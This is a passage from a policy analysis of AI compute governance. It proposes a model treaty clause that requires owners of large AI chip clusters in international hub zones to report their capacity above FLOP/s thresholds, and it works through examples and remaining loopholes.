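Better chips don't push more sites over a threshold set in megawatts, but they let the sites below it do more computing without a report. Under the power assumptions used for checking reports, 50 megawatts supplies 25,000 to 29,000 H100s or 18,000 to 21,000 Blackwell chips, and the Blackwell site is nearly twice as fast.

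An annual review of the FLOP/s threshold is better than an automatic annual increase. An automatic increase would keep the number of reports steady, but training methods also improve, so a cluster that falls below the new threshold may be at least as worrying as before. At each review, officials would publish the number of filings, say how many they used, and either change the threshold or give reasons for keeping it. If they miss a review, the old threshold stays in force, because too many reports do less harm than none, provided the reports are short.

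### A model clause

The clause below is written for a zone agreement. Both states would also enact it as domestic law and state expressly that it applies inside the zone, since courts might otherwise limit it to home territory.

1. A person must report the computing capacity it holds in the zone if that capacity is at least 10¹⁹ operations per second and its group holds at least 10²⁰ worldwide. A person that cannot establish its group's total must report.
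2. Capacity means the combined peak speed of all installed AI chips at 16-bit precision, without sparsity, whether or not a network joins them. A person holds a chip if it owns the chip or has sole use of it for 30 days or more.
3. A group is a person together with every company that it controls, that controls it, or that has the same controller. Control means owning at least half of a company or having the power to direct how its machines are used.
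4. "Person" includes a government and any public body.
5. The person must file every quarter. The report must give the address, owner and operator of each site in the zone, the highest number of chips of each model there during the quarter, and planned additions for the next six months.
6. The report must name the country of any other site that has trained a model jointly with machines in the zone.
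7. The report goes to the state that the zone agreement names, or to the host state if it names none. If that state or a body it controls holds the capacity, the report goes to the other state.
8. The recipient must keep the report confidential, but may tell the other state whether a person has filed.
9. A site operator must ask every customer drawing more than 10 megawatts for proof that it has filed or need not file, and must give the recipient the name of any customer that refuses.
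10. A person that divides capacity in order to avoid a report must report it as if undivided and pay a penalty.

The 10¹⁹ threshold equals 4,000 Blackwell chips, so a large cloud company does not have to file just because it keeps a few racks in a hub. Asking for the quarter's highest count, instead of the count on one day, stops an owner from lowering the number it reports by emptying a hall just before the deadline.

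#### A single site held through a foreign subsidiary

A Saudi-incorporated subsidiary of a Californian company owns 60,000 Blackwell chips in an Extended Hub whose guest country is the United States. The chips total 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the subsidiary must report them. The clause depends on whether the machines are in the zone, so the owner's Saudi incorporation makes no difference.

If the agreement names the United States, the United States gets the report. Otherwise Saudi Arabia gets it, and the United States would learn only whether the company had filed. Even when the United States gets the report, enforcement is the weak point because the subsidiary's assets are in Saudi Arabia. The United States would need Saudi courts to collect a fine unless the agreement also makes the parent company liable. The agreement should do this, because the parent decides whether the subsidiary complies.

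#### A government's own cluster

The Indian government owns 60,000 chips in a Private Hub and uses them for its own ministries. In the table of eight results, nobody had to report this cluster under either set of rules. Under the model clause, India must report it to Saudi Arabia, even if the agreement names India as the recipient.

India could well refuse to sign such a clause, particularly if its defence ministry used the hall. The two states could compromise on a report that gives the capacity only to the nearest power of ten, with no chip models or plans. Saudi Arabia could still tell from this that the hall holds a large cluster and not an archive. If India signed and then didn't file, Saudi Arabia could not realistically fine it or send in inspectors. It could complain, or end the arrangement under the draft Hub Law if its security was at stake. These are slow remedies for a missing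 report, and enforcement is the weakest part of the clause.

#### A cluster split between the zone and home

The Californian company holds 24,000 chips in the hub through its Saudi branch and 24,000 in Virginia. The hub's capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s exceeds the lower threshold, and the group's total of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s exceeds the higher one. The company must report the hub without anyone having to examine the link between the sites. If the sites train a model together, the report must also name the United States.

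The clause alone would not get the United States a report on the Virginia machines. US domestic law would also have to apply the same test to sites at home, so a guest should enact the rule for its whole territory, not only for the zone. If the second site were in a country with no rule, officials would know that the company had large capacity somewhere else, but not where, unless the two sites had trained a model together.

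The clause does not cover the hall near Riyadh in the first example, which has 20,000 chips and no sister site, because its capacity is half the threshold. A state that wants reports on halls of that size needs a lower threshold.

### What still escapes

Unrelated owners can pool capacity without any one group reaching the threshold. For example, three companies that each hold 20,000 Blackwell chips in one hub could train a model together with a combined 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The cash rules cover a similar arrangement, in which several people deposit money on behalf of one person. The model clause covers pooled chips if a single developer has sole use of all 60,000 for a month, because the developer then holds them. It doesn't cover partners who each keep their own machines and combine only the results.

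A separate duty to report training runs would work better than treating the partners in a run as one group, because a run on all 60,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. Treating the partners as one group would require them to disclose their holdings to one another, and a loose network of volunteers might not know who all its members are. The duty on training runs would cover only developers that some law reaches, so a partnership with no company in Europe, California or another regulating state, and no plans to sell there, could still avoid it.

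A company can also keep 3,900 chips in the zone and the other 44,000 elsewhere. The chips in the zone fall just below the 10¹⁹ threshold, so the company owes no report there, but officials miss only a small cluster.

A developer that rents by the hour from several cloud companies never has sole use of any chip for 30 days. The cloud companies would report their own clusters, but their filings would not connect those clusters to the developer. A shorter period would cover more of these developers, but also a great many ordinary customers, whose rentals change from day to day.
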